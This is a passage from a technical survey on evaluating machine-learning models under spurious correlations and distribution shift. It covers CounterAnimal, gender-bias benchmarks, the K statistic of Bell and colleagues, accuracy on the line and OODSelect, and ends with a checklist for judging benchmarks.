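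The table is consistent with some such advantage. The model used for selection drops six to eight points more than models with the same network but different training data. Those models still drop by more than 20 points, so most of the effect carries over to them. Wang and colleagues sensibly left out both the ViT-B/32 network and the LAION-400M data when they studied the effect of scale.

The objection applies more strongly to their finding that ImageNet-trained models were more robust than CLIP. They chose the animals and backgrounds because a CLIP model failed on them, so CLIP's weaknesses are overrepresented. ImageNet-A has the opposite problem, because its makers chose images that ImageNet-trained networks misclassified. It would be fairer to build a separate test set from each family's failures and test every model on both. As with worst groups, the designer should also select backgrounds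 using half of the photographs and score models on the other half.

This kind of selection can distort rankings of language models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test sets with AFLite, which discards examples that simple classifiers can solve using a chosen model's features. Filtering with stronger models lowered every model's score, and the ranking depended on which model was used for filtering. On two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, all the scores were between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change a model's rank. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can remove necessary skills from a test because the filtering model already has them.

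*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of medical-safety conversations in Japanese, names the models that filtered its questions. It compares 15 models from the same families as those filters with three models from other families, over 2,345 questions. Two of the filter families scored higher than the outside models, but both are also known for strong safety training, so the difference doesn't establish an unfair advantage. A second comparison accounts for this better. For each family, it takes 300 questions that the family's own model generated and 300 from other families, then subtracts each model's average score and each question's average score. This removes differences in overall safety between models but would leave any advantage a model has on its own family's questions.

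### Does the background cause the errors?

Accuracy may drop on CounterAnimal's hard group for reasons other than the background, since animals on grass may also be further away or in different poses. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid one region of each image at a time from a CLIP model and measured how much this weakened the image's match with the predicted class. They classed an error as background-driven if the most influential regions lay mainly in the background.

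The model got 32.1% of easy images and 46.6% of hard ones wrong, but only 6.2% of the easy errors and 7.3% of the hard ones were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on 2.0% of easy images and 3.4% of hard ones, which accounts for about a tenth of the gap in error rates. In most errors, the model confused similar animals.

This method probably underestimates the role of the background. Suppose a model can't tell two similar birds apart by appearance but has learned to associate one of them with water. If that bird appears on land, the model loses its only useful clue and may misclassify the bird while attending entirely to it. The method would count this as a confusion between similar animals, though the usual background would have prevented it.

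Removing the background gives more direct evidence. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used OCCAM to isolate the animal before classification. For two large CLIP models, the gaps between the groups stayed at around 10 and 6 points with or without the background, so the background alone can't explain them.

Agarwal and colleagues instead built a new benchmark, COVAR, in which an image-editing model places objects from 33 classes in 20 settings. Accuracy was an average of 24 points lower than on the original photographs. It barely fell for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Editing may introduce flaws that also lower accuracy. A designer could measure their effect by having the editing model replace each background with another of the same kind.

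Researchers can also search inside a model for the features it uses. Neuhaus (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, did this for an ImageNet classifier and collected real images that contain a spurious feature but not the object associated with it. If a model still predicts the object, the feature is a likely cause. *From What to How* (2025) examined CLIP's internal components and found more than 220 failure cases. CLIP was less affected by spurious features than linear classifiers were, but was much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with text in images. The test included 50 features from the earlier ImageNet work, so part of CLIP's advantage may again come from how the cases were found.

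### Gender-bias benchmarks with misleading contexts

Sampling bias in a test set can also distort measurements of a model's bias. Benchmarks for gender bias in vision-language models, which take images and text as input, often compare a model's answers for photographs of men and women. But the men and women in these photographs tend to appear with different objects and in different places. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied four such benchmarks: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE.

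The first test was whether a classifier could predict gender without seeing the person. Using only a list of the objects in the image, it was 71% to 81% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 58% to 66% using backgrounds, 56% to 68% using colours, and 50% to 60% using lighting.

They then altered these features and measured gender bias again. For models that generate text, they asked questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and calculated

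YGap = share of "Yes" answers for men − share of "Yes" answers for women

For CLIP-type models, they searched for phrases such as "a photo of a doctor" and measured how far the gender ratio of the top 1,000 images was from one to one. In both cases, they reported Δ, the change in the bias score as a percentage of its original value.

| Change to the image | Effect on measured bias |
|---|---|
| Hiding 10% of objects | 20% on average for LLaVA-OneVision, a text-generating model; 17% for the smallest CLIP model |
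| Slightly blurring the background | Up to 175% for text-generating models and 43% for CLIP-type models |
| Strongly blurring the background | Up to 203% and 51% |
| Changing the lighting | Below 10% in nearly all cases |

The lighting result is a useful control because lighting was the feature least related to gender. It suggests that editing an image doesn't by itself change the scores. Hiding objects also moved one model, Qwen2-VL, from the least biased on FACET to the second most biased.

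The largest percentages need careful interpretation, however, because Δ is relative to the original gap. If YGap changes from 0.02 to −0.01, Δ is 150%, but the same change from 0.20 to 0.17 gives only 15%. Hirota and colleagues exclude original gaps below 0.005 but keep other very small ones. Some results also look noisy. For Qwen2-VL on FACET, hiding 10%, 20% and 30% of objects changed the measured bias by 41%, 2% and 69%.

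Hirota and colleagues consider a benchmark free of spurious features practically impossible, because nobody can label and balance every feature and generated images have biases of their own. They propose reporting the bias score together with its average Δ, or combining them as

β = bias × (1 + αΔ)

For example, they consider a model with a YGap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with 0.03 and 50%. With α = 1, the formula gives 0.055 and 0.045, so it ranks the second model as less biased. It favours the first only if α is above 2. Reporting YGap and Δ separately is better than combining them in a score that hides the choice of α. Neither number estimates what the bias would be if men and women appeared in the same contexts. To estimate that, the designer could compare men and women photographed with similar objects and in similar places, where there are enough images.

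### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the relevant images | How much accuracy depends on those images | Whether a much larger commercial model would behave in the same way | The training data, and days of computing per model |
| Searching for near-duplicates | How many test cases have copies, and whether the copies raise the score | Overlap in style or context | The training data |
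| Collecting new test data | Accuracy on cases the model can't have seen | Whether the cases are of a familiar kind, and as hard as the old ones | New cases with labels |
| Adding a bias at fine-tuning | How much harm that bias does | Which other biases pretraining left in the model | Weights that the designer can update |

Searching for duplicates is worthwhile but can give false reassurance. If CLIP's accuracy was 69% on the few sketches with near-copies and 49.4% overall, leaving those sketches out of the test would lower its score by only 0.6 points, whereas removing the whole style from training lowered the score on renditions by 22 points.

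Test data must be created after the model was trained to rule out copies in its training data. New data are not automatically out-of-distribution, because new photographs of polar bears on snow resemble old ones. They also have to be as difficult as the old test data, which ImageNetV2 did not achieve. If the developer has released neither the training data nor the weights, new data may still be the only option.

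Adding a bias at fine-tuning gives the designer the most control. *SwordBench* (2026) trains on CounterAnimal's photographs of animals in typical habitats and tests on those in unusual ones. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and shows each animal against only one background in training. Most of its test images either reverse these pairings or are held-out images that keep them, so the two kinds need separate scores. Like the harder version of Waterbirds, this design has no counterexamples in training, so it tests what the model learned before fine-tuning. A designer who wants to test a fine-tuning method should include some counterexamples in the training data.

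As with the mechanics benchmark, the designer also needs a control model, fine-tuned from the same weights on an unbiased sample of equal size. Suppose two pretrained models score 75% and 72% on the reversed test after biased fine-tuning, and 77% and 90% after unbiased fine-tuning. Their scores after biased fine-tuning are almost the same, but the bias lowered the first model's score by 2 points and the second's by 18.

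## Checking that the benchmark measures what it claims

Benchmarks that test resistance to spurious features should rank training methods similarly. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods and found that the rankings often disagree. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, and scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Even Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Scores were about equally spread out on Waterbirds and NICO++ (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so the disagreement is not due to one benchmark being too easy to separate the methods.

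### Three tests and the statistic K

Bell and colleagues propose three tests that a benchmark should pass before anyone uses it to rank methods:

1. ERM failure: ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
2. Discriminative power: different methods must receive different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
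3. Convergent validity: the benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

The third test needs a definition of similarity. Bell and colleagues use K, which estimates how much harder the spurious association makes the task for a given model:

K = log [ P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ERM model) ]

Both models have the same architecture. The reweighted model is trained with each case weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so relying on the spurious feature no longer helps. K is high if the reweighted model assigns much higher probability to the correct labels in the worst group than the ERM model does.

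In the 1,000-case example, suppose again that a second feature matches the label in 80% of cases in every group. In the worst group, an ideal ERM model gives the correct label a probability of 31% when the second feature points to it and 3% when it doesn't. An ideal reweighted model gives 80% and 20%. Averaged over cases, with natural logarithms,

K = 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.31) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.027) = 1.16

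Unlike bias magnitude, K depends on the model as well as the data. A network given only greyscale images can't use the colours in Colored MNIST, however well they predict the label. Bell and colleagues checked that K rose when they strengthened the association between bird type and background in Waterbirds or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Replacing the reweighted model with one trained by GroupDRO gave almost the same values (a correlation of 0.97).

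They also built two benchmarks as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, and the region is so hard to recognise that a model can hardly exploit it. The last column below shows how fast a benchmark's agreement with others falls as their values of K move apart.

| Benchmark | Attribute that defines the groups | K | ERM's spread across groups (points) | Methods' spread (points) | Convergent validity |
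|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Background | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Gender | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Race and gender | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Identity mentioned | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
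| ImageNetBG | None available | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Region | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues report that ImageNetBG failed all three tests, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants failed only the third. But they set no numerical pass marks, and the spread between methods is less than a point larger on Animals vs. Plants than on ImageNetBG.

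For NICO++, K is −0.47, so reweighting made the worst group harder for the model. Spurious association is evidently not the main difficulty there, which helps explain why the NICO++ and Waterbirds rankings differ and makes averaging them hard to justify.

### What the tests miss

All three tests depend on the group labels. The version of ImageNetBG tested has no background labels, so the groups were the object classes. Its results show that this version can't reveal whether models rely on backgrounds. CheXpert passes all three tests with groups based on race and gender, but those groups would not reveal a model that depends on chest drains.

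Accuracy can also differ between groups for reasons other than a spurious feature. Animals vs. Plants has almost no usable spurious feature, yet ERM's accuracy varied by 6.5 points across its groups, probably because some kinds of photograph are harder than others. Chance can also make accuracy uneven. If a model is right on 87% of cases in every group and each group has 25 test cases, the measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points.

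K does not distinguish a spurious association from class imbalance. Suppose the first feature has no association with the label, but only 10% of cases have label 1. For those cases, an ideal ERM model gives the correct label a probability of 31% or 3%, depending on the second feature, as in the biased example. Reweighting again raises these to 80% and 20%, so K is again 1.16. Adding a third model that balances only the classes would separate the two effects. Imbalance is probably not the main cause of the K for Waterbirds, because Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes and a K of only 0.22, though it is an easier task. There is no such comparison for CelebA, where blond hair is rare.

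The convergent validity scores depend partly on which other benchmarks are in the collection. Waterbirds and Citybirds score highest partly because each has a near-copy there, with the same K and the same birds. A designer could raise any benchmark's score by adding a near-copy of it. Bell and colleagues also point out that K from an image network can't be compared with K from a language network. Yet the scores for CivilComments and MultiNLI, the only two text benchmarks, seem to depend on such comparisons, which leaves little basis for rejecting MultiNLI.

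### Choosing the benchmark most like one's own problem

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset should compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the nearest K, and use the method that performs best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. The method chosen this way had the best worst-group accuracy, or tied for it, on five of them.

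The averages are less favourable to the recipe, whose worst-group accuracy over the eight datasets is 71.8%. Always using ReSample, the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks, gives 72.3%, and always using GroupDRO, the best over all benchmarks, gives 71.5%. Most of the recipe's deficit comes from MetaShift, where it scored 7.7 points below ReSample. The "nearest" benchmark there was Colored MNIST, with a K of 0.80 against 0.18 for MetaShift, so no benchmark was a close match. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from different regions of the world, the recipe beat GroupDRO by 0.6 points, which is too little to mean much after three training runs.

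Computing K also requires group labels and enough test cases in the worst group. Someone who has those can compare methods directly on their own data, which gives better evidence than results on a similar benchmark. The recipe's advantage is that it requires training only two models, whereas trying 22 methods with 16 settings each, as Bell and colleagues did, requires training 352.

### Accuracy on the line

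Another check is to compare models instead of methods. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared ID and OOD accuracy across many architectures, settings, training-set sizes and training lengths. The two were strongly correlated on new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on iWildCam. The correlation was weaker on Camelyon17 and on some artificially damaged images.

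The points lie close to a straight line after a probit transformation:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gaining a point is harder. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, models with ID accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% have OOD accuracies of 57%, 70% and 79%. Each loses at least 15 points under the shift, but their ranking stays the same. Accuracy on the line therefore describes how models rank, not how much accuracy they lose.

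A harmful spurious feature should produce the opposite pattern, because models that rely on it more gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in Camelyon17, although some researchers had taken the lack of such cases as a sign that real shifts are mild. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the test hospital.

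Teney and colleagues then trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed each to use different features. These models covered a wider range. OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the model with the best ID score was not the best at the new hospital. The downward trend disappeared when they plotted only the ordinary models after ten passes, with all ten networks together. A study that compares only finished models could easily miss it. However, the trend is clearest among models trained specifically to be different, which few developers would consider using.

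### Does the line mean that a benchmark is misspecified?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a benchmark showing accuracy on the line can't test resistance to spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that a benchmark is misspecified when models that use every association in the training data still do well on the OOD test. On a well-specified benchmark, relying on the spurious feature lowers the OOD score.

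*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper from the same line of work, states that for a benchmark to be well-specified, the spurious association must reverse in the OOD data or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. A change in the association is not enough on its own. In the 1,000-case example, the first feature matches the label in 90% of training cases and the second in 80%. If the first matches in 85% of test cases, a model that follows it still beats one that follows the second. The benchmark is well-specified for these two models only if the first feature's match rate falls below 80%.

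Teney and colleagues' linear model makes it possible to calculate the noise condition. Suppose that the reliable features predict a numerical target with error variance σ², and that the spurious feature equals the target plus noise, with variance v_train in training and v_test in the test. The best ID model uses both kinds of feature. It does worse on the OOD test than a model restricted to the reliable features only if

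v_test > σ² + 2 · v_train

With σ² = 0.36 and v_train = 0.25, the noise variance has to exceed 0.86, more than three times its training value. Doubling the variance to 0.5 would make the association much weaker, but models would still score better on the test by using it. A designer needs a smaller shift when the reliable features are better.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line. They count only a few as well-specified. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, they advise designers to look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change an association in real data. Among artificial tests, the reversed environment of Colored MNIST is clearly well-specified, because a model that relies on colour is far less accurate there than one that relies on shape.

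But the line is an imperfect sign of misspecification, because it also depends on which models the evaluator compares. Suppose several models use the spurious feature in 30% of cases and the reliable features in the other 70%. The spurious feature predicts the correct label 90% of the time in the ID data and 50% in the OOD data. The models differ only in their accuracy when using the reliable features, which ranges from 60% to 80%. Their ID accuracy then ranges from 69% to 83% and their OOD accuracy from 57% to 71%, and the two rise together in a straight line. Yet each model would do better on the OOD test if it used only the reliable features, so the benchmark is well-specified despite the line.

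A missing or reversed line is also ambiguous. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make the correlation negative. A comparison with a model trained on an unbiased sample of equal size is more reliable than either pattern. If that model doesn't score higher on the OOD set, the benchmark can't reward methods for removing the association. The mechanics benchmark lacked this control.

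### Searching for hidden failures

A positive correlation over a whole test set can hide cases on which better ID models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such cases with a procedure named OODSelect:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models on a dataset's ID data, and record which OOD cases each one gets right.
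2. Fix the size of the subset to be found.
3. Give every OOD case a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the chosen cases as low as possible.
4. Use 60% of the models for this search, 20% to choose its settings and the last 20% to report the correlation.

The table shows the largest subsets that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

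| OOD data | Correlation, all cases | Largest subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
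| TerraIncognita, one location | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays have a subset here that covers more than half of the OOD set. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so the negative result probably comes from a few unusual models. Camelyon17 also shows how much the choice of models matters. Its linear trend is weak in Miller and colleagues' study and reversed in Teney and colleagues', while the correlation here reaches 0.99.

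Any search for the lowest correlation will find low ones in the data it searches. Reporting results on models held back from the search is a good safeguard, because it rules out coincidences in the errors of particular models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter check on the X-rays, using different families of architecture for the search and the final test. The negative correlation weakened but remained. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets of the same sizes and in subsets of the cases least similar to the ID data.

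These controls do not rule out causes that affect all models alike, such as wrong labels. Suppose an OOD set with two classes has 1,000 images. Every model gets the same 500 right. On another 400, accuracy rises from 50% for the weakest model to 90% for the best. The last 100 are like these 400 but have the wrong label, so measured accuracy on them falls from 50% to 10% as models improve. Over the whole set, accuracy rises from 75% to 87%. But a search for a subset could keep the 500 easy images, the 100 mislabelled ones and 90 of the others. On this subset, which is 69% of the data, accuracy falls steadily from 86.2% to 85.7% as models improve. The correlation would be strongly negative for new models too, although there is no spurious feature and the best model is only about half a point worse than the weakest on the subset.

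Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue against label noise as an explanation, citing a correlation near zero among the cases most often misclassified. The correlation is exactly zero in the small subsets, probably because nearly every model gets all of those cases wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. But it reaches −0.44 in a larger subset of misclassified X-rays.

Label noise is a weaker explanation for their results with vision-language models, which were not trained on the ID data. On the selected images from PACS, VLCS and TerraIncognita, these models' accuracy rose with their ID accuracy (correlations of 0.62 to 0.84), whereas wrong labels should make better models of any kind score lower. This evidence is not conclusive, because images that are easy for all the trained models may still separate strong vision-language models from weak ones, which would raise the correlation.

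Two further controls would help settle this. Running the same search on unused in-distribution cases would show how large a "failing" subset it finds without any shift. Experts could also relabel a mix of selected and unselected cases without knowing which are which.

It would also help to know what the selected cases have in common. In the chest X-rays, a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs occurs in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all OOD images. The difference is statistically significant but small. If these conditions are part of the cause, models that perform better ID should also perform worse on newly collected X-rays of patients who have them. Until someone tests this, an OODSelect subset is useful for finding failures but is only weak evidence of what caused them.

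### When accuracy on the line is useful

When a benchmark shows accuracy on the line and its OOD data represent the deployment, the model with the best ID score is probably also the best one to deploy. A benchmark can therefore be misspecified for testing reliance on spurious features and still be a sound guide to average performance. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows that the rate at which pairs of networks agree also follows a line, which developers can use to estimate OOD accuracy without OOD labels.

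The chest-drain example, in which 80% of pneumothorax patients at both hospitals have a drain, shows how both can be true. Model A below is the model from that example. Model B finds fewer of the cases with a drain but more of those without.

| | With a drain | Without a drain | All cases, old hospital | All cases, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 86% | 86% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 78% | 78% |

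The old hospital's data correctly predict which model will find more cases at the new one, but Model B is better for untreated patients. A model for diagnosing new patients has to work before anyone inserts a drain, so for that purpose an association can be spurious even if it holds at both hospitals. Some researchers hold that such an association isn't spurious, which is reasonable when the goal is to predict the average.

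### Realistic biases may not make ERM fail

Real biases are often weak or affect few cases, so a benchmark that reproduces them faithfully may fail Bell and colleagues' first test. The table shows results for an ideal ERM model in three versions of the running example. In all three, the second feature matches the label in 80% of cases.

| Bias in the training data | Magnitude (nats) | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Spread across groups (points) | K |
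|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common: 90% match, all cases | 0.51 | 90% | 0% | 50 | 1.16 |
| Strong and rare: 90% match, 5% of cases | 0.51 | 80.5% | 0% | 38 | 1.16 |
| Weak and common: 75% match, all cases | 0.14 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.46 |

The rare bias passes the test easily if the evaluator can measure performance on the worst group, but a random test set would have to be large. That group makes up 0.5% of cases, so the test set would need 20,000 cases to include the roughly 100 required for a standard error of five points. The designer can avoid needing so many by collecting extra test cases from the rare group while keeping the training data realistic. The group's true share is then needed only to compute an overall average.

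The weak bias fails the test completely, because the second feature is more predictive and the ideal model follows it whenever the two disagree. The bias still affects the predicted probabilities. The model is 92% confident when the features agree and 57% confident when they disagree, but in the unbiased population it would be right 80% of the time in both cases. If a clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 90%, using this model will lead to unnecessary treatment, even though its accuracy is unaffected. K detects the problem because it uses probabilities. A designer who expects weak bias should therefore score probabilities, or the decisions based on them, rather than accuracy alone.

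If ERM does well even on a large worst group and with suitable measures, the designer should strengthen the bias in steps until ERM fails. Its failure on the stronger versions shows that the test can detect reliance, so its success at the realistic level is evidence that the bias does that model little harm. With so little harm to repair, the realistic version can't show which method repairs it best, but it can still show which methods make things worse, as Learning from Failure did in Kuang and colleagues' low-prevalence data. It therefore makes sense to require that ERM fail at some strength of bias, but not at every strength.

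### A checklist for judging a benchmark

The order matters, because a failure at one step can make the later results meaningless.

1. Identify the claim. The benchmark should either predict accuracy in a named deployment or test reliance on a named feature, and each later step depends on which.
2. Find out how the cases entered the training and test sets. For a deployment claim, the test cases must represent the people or objects the model will serve. For a reliance claim, the association must change between the two sets.
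3. Search the training data, and the pretraining data if they are public, for copies and close relatives of the test cases.
4. Count the test cases in every group, and have someone check a sample of labels from the worst one.
5. Train ERM on the biased data and on an unbiased sample of the same size, and compare the two models on the same test cases. If they score the same, increase the bias. If they still score the same at every strength, the benchmark can't detect this bias.
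6. For a reliance claim, confirm that the model trained without the association has the higher OOD score. If it doesn't, the benchmark is misspecified for that claim.
7. Plot OOD against ID accuracy for many models, including early checkpoints, and repeat the plot for each group. A rising line supports choosing models by ID score for similar deployments, but only for the groups in which it appears.
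8. Compare the differences between methods with the variation between training runs and between environments. If the differences are no larger, the ranking is mostly noise.
9. Compare the ranking with that of a similar benchmark built from different data. If they disagree, work out how the two tasks differ before averaging them.
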